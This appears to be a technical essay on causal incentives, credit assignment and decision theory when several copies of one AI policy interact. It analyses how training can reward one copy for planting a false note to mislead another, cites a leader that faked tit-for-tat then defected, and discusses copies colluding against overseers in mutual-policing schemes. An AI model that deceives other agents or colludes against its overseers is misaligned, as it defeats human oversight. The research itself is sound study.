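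A reset is meant to stop A from affecting B. In causal terms, a reset is an intervention, since the developers set the environment to its starting state whatever the copies did. This cuts the arrows into that state, but no others. If the developers restore the files but keep the error logs, A can still affect B through the logs. A can also affect B through a shared store of downloaded software, a developer who read A's report, or the weights, if training updated them on A's results. A reset ends the causal episode only if it closes every such channel, and even a sealed environment sends its scores to the training algorithm.

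If an episode includes everything an action affects, it is nearly useless as a boundary for myopia. An agent that ignored everything outside that episode would ignore only things its choice couldn't change, so ignoring them wouldn't rule out any plan.

### Affecting an outcome and gaining by it

Most of A's effects are of no use to A. For example, its edits warm a processor and lengthen a log, but no reward depends on either. The worry about copies working for each other concerns only the outcomes that A would benefit from influencing.

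An older idea, the value of control, comes close to picking these out. A variable has value of control if the agent could get more reward by setting it at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this falls short as an account of behaviour, because by this measure a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so. They required both that the agent can influence the variable and that it gains something through that influence.

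Everitt and colleagues give the definition its current form and call it an instrumental control incentive. An agent facing decision D, with observations pa, has one on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some alternative decision d for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}\,]$$

Here U is the sum of the agent's rewards, and X_d is the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. The left side is the expected value of U when X is set to X_d, while the decision itself and everything it influences by other routes stay as they were.

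When B's policy in the repository game is fixed, only A has a decision to make. With the earlier numbers (a bonus of 2, and B using nine in ten tidy files and one in ten untidy ones), tidying is optimal under own-return credit and earns A 0.8 on average. If A still tidies and receives the −1 for it, but the file stays as it would have been had A left it alone, A's average reward falls to −1 + 0.2 = −0.8. Because the two averages differ, A has a control incentive on the file. Without the bonus, the same change to the file doesn't affect A's reward, so A has no control incentive on it, though the file is still in A's causal episode.

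With team credit, the incentive returns even without the bonus, because B's reward is now part of U and depends on the file. A control incentive therefore depends on both kinds of episode, since the credited rewards make up U and the causal arrows determine what can change it.

Everitt and colleagues proved a graphical test for control incentives when there is a single decision. A diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to one of the agent's utility nodes. Both parts of the path are necessary. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent chooses, and the substitution changes nothing. If no path leads from X to a utility node, the substitution may change X but doesn't change any reward. Conversely, they show that for any diagram with such a path, some choice of functions and probabilities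 produces the incentive, though other choices may not.

The test shows how changing the reward changes an agent's incentives. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. A path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the system may gain by making users more emotional and easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model trained on the user's original tastes. This removes the path through the user's changed opinions but keeps the incentive to choose attractive posts. The overseer who inspects A's file and immediately gives A the estimated bonus has a similar effect. A still has an incentive to control the file, but not B's choice, because A's reward no longer depends on that choice.

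The definition of a control incentive deliberately leaves out side effects. Suppose the quickest way for A to pass its own tests is to rename a function that B's code relies on. Every optimal policy for A breaks B's code, but A gains nothing from the breakage, so it has no control incentive on B's results. Researchers in this area call the wider notion an impact incentive, which covers any tendency of optimal behaviour to influence a variable, whether as a means to reward or as a by-product.

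*Agent Incentives* and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) disagree about what counts as an incentive to influence something. The 2024 paper describes an objective that rewards only the randomness of the policy. The best policy acts entirely at random, and random acts can still change the people or things around the agent. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition in *Agent Incentives*, the agent has no incentive to influence them. The 2024 paper says it does, to avoid assuming that accidental influence is mostly harmless. The control incentive is the relevant one for whether A would work on B's behalf, since the worry is that A aims at something in B's future. Someone who has to repair the broken code may care more about impact.

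### Removing the reason and leaving the effect

If an agent can affect an outcome without being rewarded for it, a designer might remove the reward and leave the effect alone. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to do this for parts of the environment they call delicate, such as a person's political beliefs. It is hard to write a suitable reward for these parts and easy to do harm by manipulating them. Their method trains the agent on the reward it would earn if its action had no influence on the delicate part.

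In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path always earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but taking it achieves nothing while a person is standing on it. The agent can also barge the person into the river, which earns no reward but clears the path. An ordinary reward maximiser does this first, then takes the short path and earns 10.

Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate. To value each action, they compute its reward with the person held in place on the path:

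$$\text{credit}(a) = \mathcal{U} \text{ under action } a, \text{ with } Z \text{ as it would be under a default action}$$

Z is the delicate part. Barging no longer makes the short path more valuable, because in the calculation the person never moves. The agent takes the long path and earns 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the calculation starts with the person already there, and the agent takes the short path. To show this, the researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short path, and its reward averaged 1.43.

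The same move works on A. Suppose we treat B's choice as delicate, with a default in which A leaves the file alone. Tidying then earns A −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, which is the −1 for tidying plus the bonus A would have received by default. Leaving the file earns 0.2, and so does leaving it with a note that falsely declares it clean, however often the note fools B. A no longer has a reason to mislead B, but it no longer has a reason to tidy either. What A leaves behind still affects B, so the causal episode is as large as before. A also still receives credit for the bonus, though at the value it would have had in a hypothetical round where A left the file alone. The change therefore wouldn't show up in a list of credited rewards or a list of affected outcomes.

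The calculation needs a forecast of Z that doesn't depend on what the agent does, or the incentive comes back. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how Z drifts on its own, or freezing Z at its present value. They also report, from the theory of causal effects, that no experiment can measure these path-specific effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions. The designer therefore needs a simulator or an approximation.

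Removing an agent's incentive to affect something makes the agent safe only if its behaviour without that incentive does little harm, a condition the researchers call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right way but survives fumbling or even use as a mallet. In a simulated news service, they treated users' preferences as delicate and scored the recommending networks as though those preferences had not changed. Preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with about the same accuracy. They still drifted because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their preferences. A repository is probably closer to this news service than to the puzzle box, because copies that aren't trying to affect each other still overwrite files and break builds.

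### One agent and one decision

Everitt and colleagues proved their test for diagrams with one decision by one agent. They point out that it applies more widely, because one can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, or fill in the policies for later decisions and study the earliest. Filling in B's policy made the calculation for A possible. These methods don't remove the test's other limits. It can't rank incentives by strength, and it requires a correct diagram, which is hard to draw for a software project in which nobody has listed the channels between copies.

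In 2023 Hammond and colleagues wrote that work on these incentives had been limited to one agent and one decision, and hoped that their causal games would help extend it. Their description was fair for control incentives but slightly too broad for observations, since Lee and Bareinboim had published a criterion in 2020 for which observations matter when there are several decisions. In Hammond and colleagues' worked example, a human and a robot share one reward and act in turns, but they apply the test only after assuming that every action except the robot's last has already happened.

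They give a reason to expect trouble with several agents. A single agent never loses by gaining an observation, since it can ignore the observation, but an agent in a game can lose if the others know what it sees. If A knows that B reads notes, A may write false ones, and B might do better if it couldn't read them.

The definition is also difficult to apply because it refers to "every optimal policy", and in a game A's best policy depends on B's. Suppose the bonus is 2 and B plans to rewrite every file. A then does best to leave the file untidy, and B loses nothing by its plan, since it never encounters a tidy file. Now suppose B plans to use tidy files and rewrite untidy ones. A does best to tidy the file, and B does best to use it. Both cases are equilibria, meaning that neither copy can gain by changing only its own policy, but A has a control incentive on the file only in the second.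 Game theorists can rule out the first equilibrium by requiring B's plan to be sensible even for a tidy file it never expects to see. Whether a trained policy meets that requirement depends on how often it encountered tidy files in training.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026), the most recent extension, covers one agent making many decisions. Its models leave some variables open, so that the results of one model can fill the open variables of another. Benthall and Lujan call the variables that connect two models the bridge. A structural causal decision process repeats one such model, with the end of each period feeding the start of the next and later rewards discounted. This suits a repository that passes from one task to another, because the model doesn't require a final period.

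Their work also shows how much a bridge must include. In a simple model of saving, only a consumer's bank balance connects this year to next year. If people also judge next year's spending against what they got used to this year, the bridge must include past spending too, or the analysis of next year will be wrong. Likewise, a bridge from A to B must include every feature of A's work that can affect B's rewards.

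Benthall and Lujan prove that one can solve the later part first, by itself, if the bridge gives no further information about the later rewards once the later decisions and everything observed at those decisions are known. They don't claim that this condition is necessary. It would hold for a copy that reads the whole file, but not for a coding model that opens only some of the files it depends on, because the unopened files affect its reward other than through what it sees.

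Benthall and Lujan leave games with several agents to future work and give no test for control incentives in their processes. So the proven method for A and B is still to fix B's policy and study one decision by A. That works as long as B's policy would stay the same when A's changes, which is doubtful when the same weights produce both policies.

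## One decision or the shared policy

When both copies run on the same weights, a single action by A can have a different effect from a change to the policy that produced it, and the two effects can even have opposite signs. "What A affects" could therefore mean the effects of the action or the effects of changing the policy.

A prisoner's dilemma between two copies shows the difference. Each copy chooses once whether to cooperate, without seeing the other's choice. Cooperating costs a copy 1 and gives the other copy 2. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

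| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If A cooperates with probability p_A and B with probability p_B, the expected payoffs are

$$U_A = -p_A + 2p_B, \qquad U_B = 2p_A - p_B$$

Suppose A switches from defecting to cooperating while p_B stays where it is. A loses 1 and B gains 2, so the pair's total rises by 1. Now suppose that one policy runs both copies, so that both probabilities equal p. Then U_A = −p + 2p = p, and U_B is the same. Raising p raises each copy's expected payoff at a rate of 1, because

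$$\frac{dU_A}{dp} = \frac{\partial U_A}{\partial p_A} + \frac{\partial U_A}{\partial p_B} = -1 + 2 = 1$$

The +2 comes entirely from B's choice, which A doesn't cause. The copies draw their actions separately, and if someone forced A to cooperate, B would still cooperate with probability p.

Training on these payoffs can make both copies worse off. Under own-return credit, B's gift cancels out of A's average update because A's action can't change it, so only the cost remains. With p = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the two copies' updates together lower the weight by 0.05 on average, which reduces p to about 0.4875 and lowers each copy's expected payoff. If this continues, p and the expected payoffs approach 0. Under team credit, the same step raises p to about 0.5125.

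Own-return credit goes wrong here because it doesn't follow the slope of any copy's payoff under the shared policy. To follow the slope of U_A, the algorithm would have to credit A's payoff to both draws, which gives a slope of −1 through A's draw and +2 through B's. Williams's guarantee that REINFORCE climbs expected reward doesn't apply because every unit in his networks received the same reward.

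### The policy as a node

To work out what would change if the policy changed, modellers need a node for the policy in the diagram. Hammond and colleagues add one for every decision, with an arrow into that decision. They call it a decision rule variable, and its value is a rule for choosing, such as "cooperate with probability 0.3". Modellers can then override a single decision without changing any rule, or replace a rule by intervening on its node. Agents who know about a new rule can adapt to it, as the insurance firms did to the pricing ban.

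Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market in which workers are hard-working or lazy with equal probability. University costs a hard-working worker 1 and a lazy one 2, and a job is worth 5. An automated hiring system bases its decisions only on whether an applicant has a degree. In one equilibrium, everyone attends university and the system hires graduates. If a worker is forced to attend without the system's designers knowing, that worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 on average. If instead a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the designers know this, a degree no longer indicates whether its holder is hard-working. The system's best policy is then to hire everyone, and the average worker gets 5 − 0.75 = 4.25.

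In those graphs each policy node feeds a single decision. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, let one node feed several, with each arrow standing for an independent draw from the same rule. This is what the two copies need:

| Node | Arrows in from |
|---|---|
| Shared policy | none |
| A's choice | Shared policy |
| B's choice | Shared policy |
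| A's payoff | A's choice, B's choice |
| B's payoff | A's choice, B's choice |

Only the two payoffs are descendants of A's choice. Setting A's choice by hand cuts the arrow from the policy to that choice and leaves the arrow to B's choice in place. Both choices and both payoffs are descendants of the policy node, so the policy's causal episode is larger than either decision's.

The gap between one decision's effects and the policy's widens when the copies never interact. If A and B work in sealed repositories, each copy's choice affects only its own reward, but changing the policy affects both. With a thousand copies in a thousand sealed repositories, a single decision still has one reward in its causal episode, while the policy has a thousand. The policy also keeps affecting new outcomes for as long as anybody runs the weights, even after copy A has stopped.

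A larger causal episode doesn't always mean a larger stake. Suppose each copy can take 1 from the other at no cost. A single theft changes two payoffs. Raising the shared probability of stealing, however, leaves each copy's expected payoff at zero, because each loses as much as it takes. (The payoffs do become more variable, so they still belong to the policy's causal episode.)

### Forgetting and absent-mindedness

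Game theorists encountered shared policy nodes earlier, while studying agents with bad memories. An agent has perfect recall if it remembers everything it has seen and done. Fox and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent that lack it. A forgetful agent loses an earlier observation or the outcome of an earlier choice, but it knows which decision it is facing and can use a different rule for each. An absent-minded agent can't tell whether it has already made the decision, so it has to use the same rule every time. In the diagram, an absent-minded agent has a policy node with arrows into more than one decision.

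The standard example is the absent-minded driver, from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver on a motorway passes two exits that look the same, and on reaching one can't remember whether there has been another. In the version that Fox and colleagues use, leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving on past both pays 1. If the driver leaves with probability e at each exit, the expected payoff is

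$$4e(1-e) + (1-e)^2 = 1 + 2e - 3e^2$$

The driver's expected payoff is highest, at 4/3, when the probability e of leaving at each exit is 1/3. A driver who always leaves gets 0, and one who never leaves gets 1. Tossing a coin at home to choose between these rules can't do better than 1 either, because the driver then does the same thing at both exits and can't get the payoff of 4, which requires a fresh random draw at each exit.

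Two copies that see the same thing and don't know which copy they are stand in the same position as the absent-minded driver. For this reason, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, suggest treating a family of running instances as one agent. They imagine a recommendation system running on many phones that can't communicate with each other for a day, while the developers want to learn what users like. If every phone follows the same fixed choice, all users see the same content and the developers learn little, so each phone should randomise. An agent with perfect recall never strictly gains by randomising, so modelling the phones as one agent with perfect recall would get the case wrong.

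The same diagram describes a more ordinary case, the memoryless policy that developers often want in a Markov game. Such a policy picks an action from the current state alone and stays the same at every step. Fox and colleagues point out that an agent with this policy is absent-minded, because all its decisions over time depend on one node. A copy at step 5 is related to the same copy at step 50 as A is to B.

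Two decisions can share a policy node only if they offer the same actions and possible observations, a limit of the definition that matters for language models. In the repository game, A and B choose between different actions, so they have separate policy nodes even though one network computes both rules. A faithful diagram would need another node for the weights, with arrows into both policy nodes. In the formal theory, the agent can set each rule freely, but in a neural network an update that makes A more willing to tidy may also change what B does, and the diagram can't show by how much.

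Separate rules don't remove the difficulty when the copies must coordinate against an opponent. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again before the kick. A shot succeeds only if both picks agree and the goalkeeper dives the other way. Neither player can favour a side without the other exploiting it. But if both randomise evenly, the shooter does better by always picking left, which avoids a mismatch. So no equilibrium exists. Fox and colleagues show that one always exists if agents can randomise once at the start and fix all their choices by that draw. Copies could do this with a shared random seed.

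### What a copy's choice changes

The calculations so far have assumed an outsider who can intervene on an action or on a policy. A copy deciding whether to cooperate has to settle which of these interventions its own choice resembles, and philosophers disagree about that. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it, which counts what the choice reveals as well as what it causes. Functional decision theory recommends the policy that would turn out best if every instance of the same decision procedure followed it.

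MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express the three as operations on a diagram with policy nodes. Write D for the decision, Π for its policy node and obs for what the agent has observed:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{causal:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid do(D=d),\, \text{obs}\,] \\
\text{evidential:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid D=d,\, \text{obs}\,] \\
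\text{functional:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid do(\Pi=\pi)\,]
\end{aligned}$$

Their test case is a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with identical source code. Policies are deterministic, and the agent finds out what its policy does only by choosing. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that the shared policy cooperates. With the payoffs above, causal decision theory gives A an expected payoff of 2q − 1 for cooperating and 2q for defecting, so A defects for every q. Under evidential decision theory, A's choice implies that B makes the same choice, so the expected payoff is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Functional decision theory gives the same values as evidential decision theory, but does so by changing the policy for both copies.

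The evidential case for cooperating weakens when the copies draw their actions at random. If A knows that p is 0.6, it learns nothing about B's draw from its own, and the evidential calculation gives the same result as the causal one. A's choice is evidence about B's only while A is unsure of p. If A thinks every value of p equally likely, cooperating raises its estimate that B cooperates to 2/3, and defecting lowers it to 1/3. Cooperating is then worth −1 + 4/3 = 1/3 and defecting 2/3, so A should defect. If A thinks p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.95, the estimates are 0.905 and 0.095, so cooperating is worth 0.81 and defecting 0.19. With these payoffs, an evidential reasoner cooperates only if its choice shifts its estimate for B by more than half.

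MacDermott and colleagues show that choosing a whole policy instead of one action is not enough to make a causal reasoner cooperate. If A physically intervenes on its own policy, by changing the code's output on its own machine, B's policy stays the same, because the shared source code causes both policies and A has changed only one of them. To get cooperation, an intervention must change the code's output wherever it runs, which they call a logical intervention. They admit that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to learn the results of a logical intervention from observation and experiment. They suggest conditioning on the policy instead, which needs only ordinary probabilities and gives the same answers in nearly all the standard cases.

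The problem is easier for someone training the model. When copies load their weights from one file, editing that file, as a gradient update does, changes every copy by ordinary causation. Developers can measure a policy-level effect by changing the file, running all the copies and comparing the results, and a decision-level effect by overriding one copy's action. The puzzle about logical causes arises only for a copy in the middle of a task, because its choice doesn't change the weights file.

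Copies in a repository often act in turn, and this brings in another distinction. Suppose that A moves first, can inspect B's policy, and gives the 2 only if B would return the favour after seeing it. Once B has the 2, returning the favour costs 1 and brings nothing more. Yet if B's policy is to keep the 2, A never gives it, and each copy ends with 0, while a policy of returning the favour earns each copy 1. The structure is that of a known puzzle, the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a visible box only if it expects the agent to leave some money behind on seeing the box full. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateless if it picks the policy without taking the observation into account, and updateful if it picks an action in light of what the agent has seen. Translated to the two copies, their results come out as follows:

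| Theory | Both choose at once | B has already seen A's gift |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | defect | defect |
| Evidential | cooperate | defect |
| Functional, updateful version | cooperate | defect |
| Causal, updateless version | defect | cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless version | cooperate | cooperate |
| Functional | cooperate | cooperate |

In every row, each copy maximises only its own payoff, yet in four of the six it cooperates when both choose at once. MacDermott and colleagues raise a safety concern about this. Some proposals for keeping AI systems honest have several agents police each other and rely on each finding it best to report the others, which is mutual defection. Agents that use evidential or functional reasoning might instead cooperate with each other against their overseers.

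### When the two levels agree

The decision-level and policy-level effects on A's payoff have opposite signs in the two-copy game, but this can't happen in a large class of other games. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues study games with one player, imperfect recall and one utility function, where a strategy assigns each situation a probability distribution over actions. They ask which strategies a causal reasoner would stick to. Such a reasoner considers deviating only at the present decision and assumes that it follows the strategy everywhere else, including at other decisions that look the same. Because it can't tell which of these decisions it is facing, it weights each one by how often the strategy leads there, a rule they call generalised thirding. A strategy is an equilibrium in the causal sense if no such deviation helps in any situation the strategy reaches.

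Their theorem states that a strategy is such an equilibrium if and only if it is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point of the problem of maximising the player's expected utility, as calculated before the game starts, over all strategies. A Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point satisfies the first-order conditions that every local maximum must satisfy. Here they amount to saying that no small shift of probability from one action to another, within a situation, raises expected utility at a positive rate. The proof rests on an identity, for every situation I that the strategy μ reaches:

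$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial \mu(a \mid I)} = \mathrm{Fr}(I \mid \mu)\cdot \mathrm{EU}(a \mid \mu, I)$$

The left side is the slope of expected utility as the policy makes action a more likely wherever the situation arises. On the right, Fr is the expected number of times the situation arises, and EU is the value a causal reasoner assigns to taking a just once. So the slope for the whole policy is the value of a single decision multiplied by the expected number of times the situation arises.

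The two-copy game meets the theorem's conditions only if the copies share one utility function. Three choices of what a copy maximises show how much depends on this:

| What each copy maximises | Gain from one copy cooperating | Slope as shared p rises |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's total | +1 | +2 |
| A's payoff, with neither copy knowing whether it is A | +½ | +1 |
| The payoff of whichever copy is choosing | −1 | +1 |

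When both copies maximise the pair's total, cooperating changes that total by +1 at each of the two decisions, or +2 in all. When both maximise A's payoff, a copy is equally likely to be A, whose cooperation changes that payoff by −1, or B, whose cooperation changes it by +2. The average is +½, which gives +1 over two decisions. Both rows satisfy the identity, and a causal reasoner cooperates in both. The identity fails in the last row because "the payoff of whichever copy is choosing" means U_A at one decision and U_B at the other, so it is not a single utility function.

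Judging one decision and judging the shared policy can give different answers when each copy is credited with its own rewards. Under team credit, judging each decision separately and adding up the results gives the slope for the shared policy, so gradient methods can search for causal equilibria. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues extend the causal equilibrium to games with several players, each with its own utility function and strategy. That setting also excludes two copies that have separate payoffs but share one strategy.

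Even with a common total, the agreement holds only for small changes to the policy. Suppose the pair earns 2 if both copies contribute to a repair and nothing otherwise, and each contribution costs 0.5. If each copy contributes with probability p, the expected total is 2p² − p. Never contributing is an equilibrium in the causal sense, because a copy that contributes alone loses 0.5. Changing the shared policy to p = 1 earns the pair 1. The slope of the expected total, 4p − 1, is negative below p = 0.25 and positive above it, so training under team credit drifts towards never contributing if it starts at 0.2 and towards always contributing if it starts at 0.3. An evidential reasoner, in the sense that Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues use, supposes that the distribution it picks now also applies at every decision that looks the same. In this game it would settle only on p = 1.

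### An overseer who scores the action

Human judgement can also determine which level counts. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that chooses the action it expects an overseer to score highest, where the score is the overseer's estimate of how good the outcome is. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory, which the agent uses to maximise its score and the overseer uses to make the estimate. Oesterheld proves that the agent's theory determines the behaviour if the overseer bases the estimate on enough observation of the world that knowing the action adds nothing. If the overseer bases the estimate on the action alone, the overseer's theory determines the behaviour.

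In the two-copy game, if the overseer waits for the payoffs and scores A by its own payoff, A will defect if it reasons causally and cooperate if it reasons evidentially. Suppose instead that the overseer scores A's action immediately, before B's choice is known, and thinks the shared deterministic policy is as likely to cooperate as not. An overseer who conditions on A's action infers that B will do the same, and gives 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. An overseer who treats A's action as an intervention keeps B's chance of cooperating at one half whatever A does, and gives 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A will follow the scores whichever decision theory it uses. The credited episode is the same in both cases, because training credits A's action with one immediate score, but the first overseer trains the copies to cooperate and the second trains them to defect.

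Some dependence between copies persists even when they know their common source code. Oesterheld's model leaves this out because standard causal graphs can't represent it. He suggests adding a node for the output of the shared algorithm, and says his results then carry over directly. He leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes current reinforcement learning algorithms.

In the two-copy game, whether plain policy-gradient training favours cooperating or defecting depends on how the copies sample their actions. If each copy samples independently, crediting each with its own return gives defecting an advantage of 1, and a causal reasoner would also favour defecting. If the copies share a seed, as in the earlier example of the two sealed repositories, their choices always match. Cooperating then always returns 1 and defecting always returns 0, so the same credit rule trains both copies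 to cooperate.

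## Where the two definitions give different answers

Suppose the training code adds up the rewards of all copies that ran on the same server and credits each of those copies with the sum. A and B share a repository but run on different servers. A third copy shares A's server and works in a sealed repository. A fourth shares neither the server nor the repository. Seen from A's choice to tidy or not, the rewards fall into four groups:

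| | A's choice affects it | A's choice doesn't affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Training credits it to A | A's cost and bonus | The third copy's score |
| Training doesn't credit it to A | B's score | The fourth copy's score |

On average, an ordinary on-policy update for A responds only to A's cost and bonus. The third copy's score enters the update but cancels out, because A's choice can't change it. B's score changes with A's choice, but the formula never includes it. The average update for one decision is therefore

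$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \alpha \sum_{(j,k)\,\in\,E_{i,t}\,\cap\,C_{i,t}} w_{i,t}(j,k)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(j,k)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\,\big]$$

where E is the credited episode and C, here, contains only the rewards in the causal episode. Even some of those drop out. If A's choice makes a reward more variable without changing its average, the reward belongs to the causal episode and still adds nothing to the average update.

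*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives the gradient for any total cost that depends on a network of random and deterministic steps. Each random choice contributes the gradient of its log-probability, multiplied by the sum of the costs it influences, meaning those it connects to by a path of arrows. Crediting a choice with a cost outside that set leaves the gradient estimate correct on average but makes single updates noisier. Leaving out a cost inside the set changes the average, so training optimizes something other than the total. *Factored Policy Gradients* (2021) makes the same point about designers who have to guess which rewards an action influences, since deleting a real link introduces bias and limits the solutions that training can find.

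Some designers use the causal set of rewards to choose the credited set. *Causal Policy Gradient for Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation* (2023) describes a method for a robot that drives and moves its arms at the same time. The method estimates which reward terms each part of the action can affect, then credits each part with only those terms to reduce noise. This works because every part belongs to one robot with one total reward to maximise. Crediting each copy with only its own return does more than reduce noise, since it can drop rewards that the copy affects.

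### The repository game with an optimal B

In the repository game, a B that maximises its own reward will use a tidy file, which earns it 3, and rewrite an untidy one, which earns it 1. B can see the file, so it doesn't need to know how often A tidies. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies Markov games of this kind, in which a follower sees the leader's action and responds optimally, and that response determines the action's value to the leader.

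If A tidies, A gets −1 and later the bonus m, and B gets 3. If A leaves the file, A gets nothing and B gets 1. The advantage of tidying is −1 if training credits only the current step, m − 1 if it credits A's own return, and (m − 1) + (3 − 1) = m + 1 if it credits the team's return.

| m | Credit rule | Credited episode | Rewards A's choice affects | Advantage of tidying | What A learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
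| 0 | Current step only | (A,1) | (A,1), (B,2) | −1 | to leave the file |
| 0 | Own-return credit | (A,1), (A,2), (A,3) | (A,1), (B,2) | −1 | to leave the file |
| 0 | Team credit | all six pairs | (A,1), (B,2) | +1 | to tidy |
| 2 | Current step only | (A,1) | (A,1), (B,2), (A,3) | −1 | to leave the file |
| 2 | Own-return credit | (A,1), (A,2), (A,3) | (A,1), (B,2), (A,3) | +1 | to tidy |
| 2 | Team credit | all six pairs | (A,1), (B,2), (A,3) | +3 | to tidy |

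For a given m, A affects the same rewards in all three rows, but its behaviour changes with the credit rule. So the causal episode alone doesn't predict what A learns. The credited episode alone doesn't either, because own-return credit covers the same three pairs at m = 0 and m = 2, but A learns opposite behaviours.

Own-return and team credit train A differently on tidying whenever m is between −1 and 1. Below −1, where A is penalized by more than 1 if B uses the file, both train A not to tidy. Above 1, both train A to tidy. A developer who tested only at m = 2 would see two copies cooperating and couldn't tell which rule had trained them.

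The +3 assumes that B pursues only its own reward. If the developers put B under team credit too, B's best reply at m = 2 becomes using every file, because using an untidy file earns B nothing but brings A the bonus of 2, which is more than the 1 from rewriting. A now collects the bonus whatever it does, so (A,3) drops out of A's causal episode, and the advantage of tidying falls to −1 + 3 = 2. Changing the credit rule has changed what A affects because B learned a different policy.

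### Steering another copy

At m = 2, A's credited episode under own-return credit contains none of B's rewards, yet A learns to change what B does. The bonus explains it. Write p_t for B's probability of using a tidy file and p_u for its probability of using an untidy one. Under own-return credit, the advantage of tidying is

$$m\,(p_t - p_u) - 1$$

so training favours tidying once A's effect on B's choice, multiplied by what that choice is worth to A, exceeds the cost. Nothing in the condition refers to B's reward. Own-return credit trains A to steer B whenever B's choice feeds back into A's later reward, and it does so whether the steering helps B or hurts it. (In the terms of the incentive literature, A has a control incentive on B's choice.)

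The earlier false note, which calls an untidy file clean, is a harmful example. A earns 2 for writing the note if B believes it, 1 for tidying the file and 0 for leaving it alone. The pair's totals are 2, 4 and 1 respectively. Own-return credit therefore trains A to lie, while team credit trains it to tidy. Team credit still rewards the lie more than doing nothing, because A's bonus is larger than B's loss.

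*Oracles & Followers* (2022) describes a more elaborate case, in which the follower works out its response by querying the leader's policy before the game. One leader learned to answer the queries as if it were playing tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. The follower cooperated in response, and the leader then defected throughout the actual game and collected the maximum reward.

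All this requires that B already responds to the file, which an untrained B doesn't. If B starts out using either kind of file with probability 0.5, the advantage of tidying is −1 even with a bonus of 2, and it stays negative until the gap between p_t and p_u passes 0.5. Suppose both copies learn together under own-return credit, with a separate weight for each situation, a learning rate of 0.1 and average updates. A's chance of tidying then falls from 0.5 to about 0.32 over the first 70 rounds before it starts to rise.

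*Oracles & Followers* reports a worse outcome from the same cause. When its leaders received reward while their followers were still learning, they no longer reliably found the right equilibrium in a simple game, because the option with the higher reward took the follower longer to learn. With an added penalty for failing to coordinate, some leaders consistently learned the wrong choice.

A could also steer B by changing what B learns, and ordinary updates don't reward that. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) has a small example. A leader commits to its first action with probability p, and the follower, who earns p from its own first action and 1 − p from its second, picks the better one. The leader earns 1 + p if the follower takes the first action and 3 + p if it takes the second. Setting p just under one half keeps the follower on its second action and earns the leader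 almost 3.5. But with the follower's choice held fixed, raising p always gains the leader something, so plain policy-gradient training pushes p up to 1. The follower then switches and the leader ends with 2. To find the better commitment, the leader's update needs a second term:

$$\frac{dU_1}{d\psi} = \frac{\partial U_1}{\partial \psi} + \frac{\partial U_1}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\psi}$$

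Here ψ is the leader's weights and φ* is the weights the follower settles on in response. The second term accounts for the leader's influence through the follower's learning. Own-return credit in the repository game has no such term, so it rewards A for leaving a file that B will use this afternoon, but not for tidying so regularly that B comes to rely on tidy files next month. The example also assumes that the follower observes the leader's commitment, but a copy that sees only files may never learn the other copy's policy.

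### Credited rewards that A can't change

Training credits A with the third copy's score although A can't change it, and that score is usually pure noise. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) shows how large such noise can be. In its example, eight runs of a tool-using agent all succeed, but the grader wrongly fails one. A common training method subtracts the group's average from each run's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The misgraded run gets a credit of −2.47 and each of the others gets +0.35, though none of the eight did anything to cause the difference.

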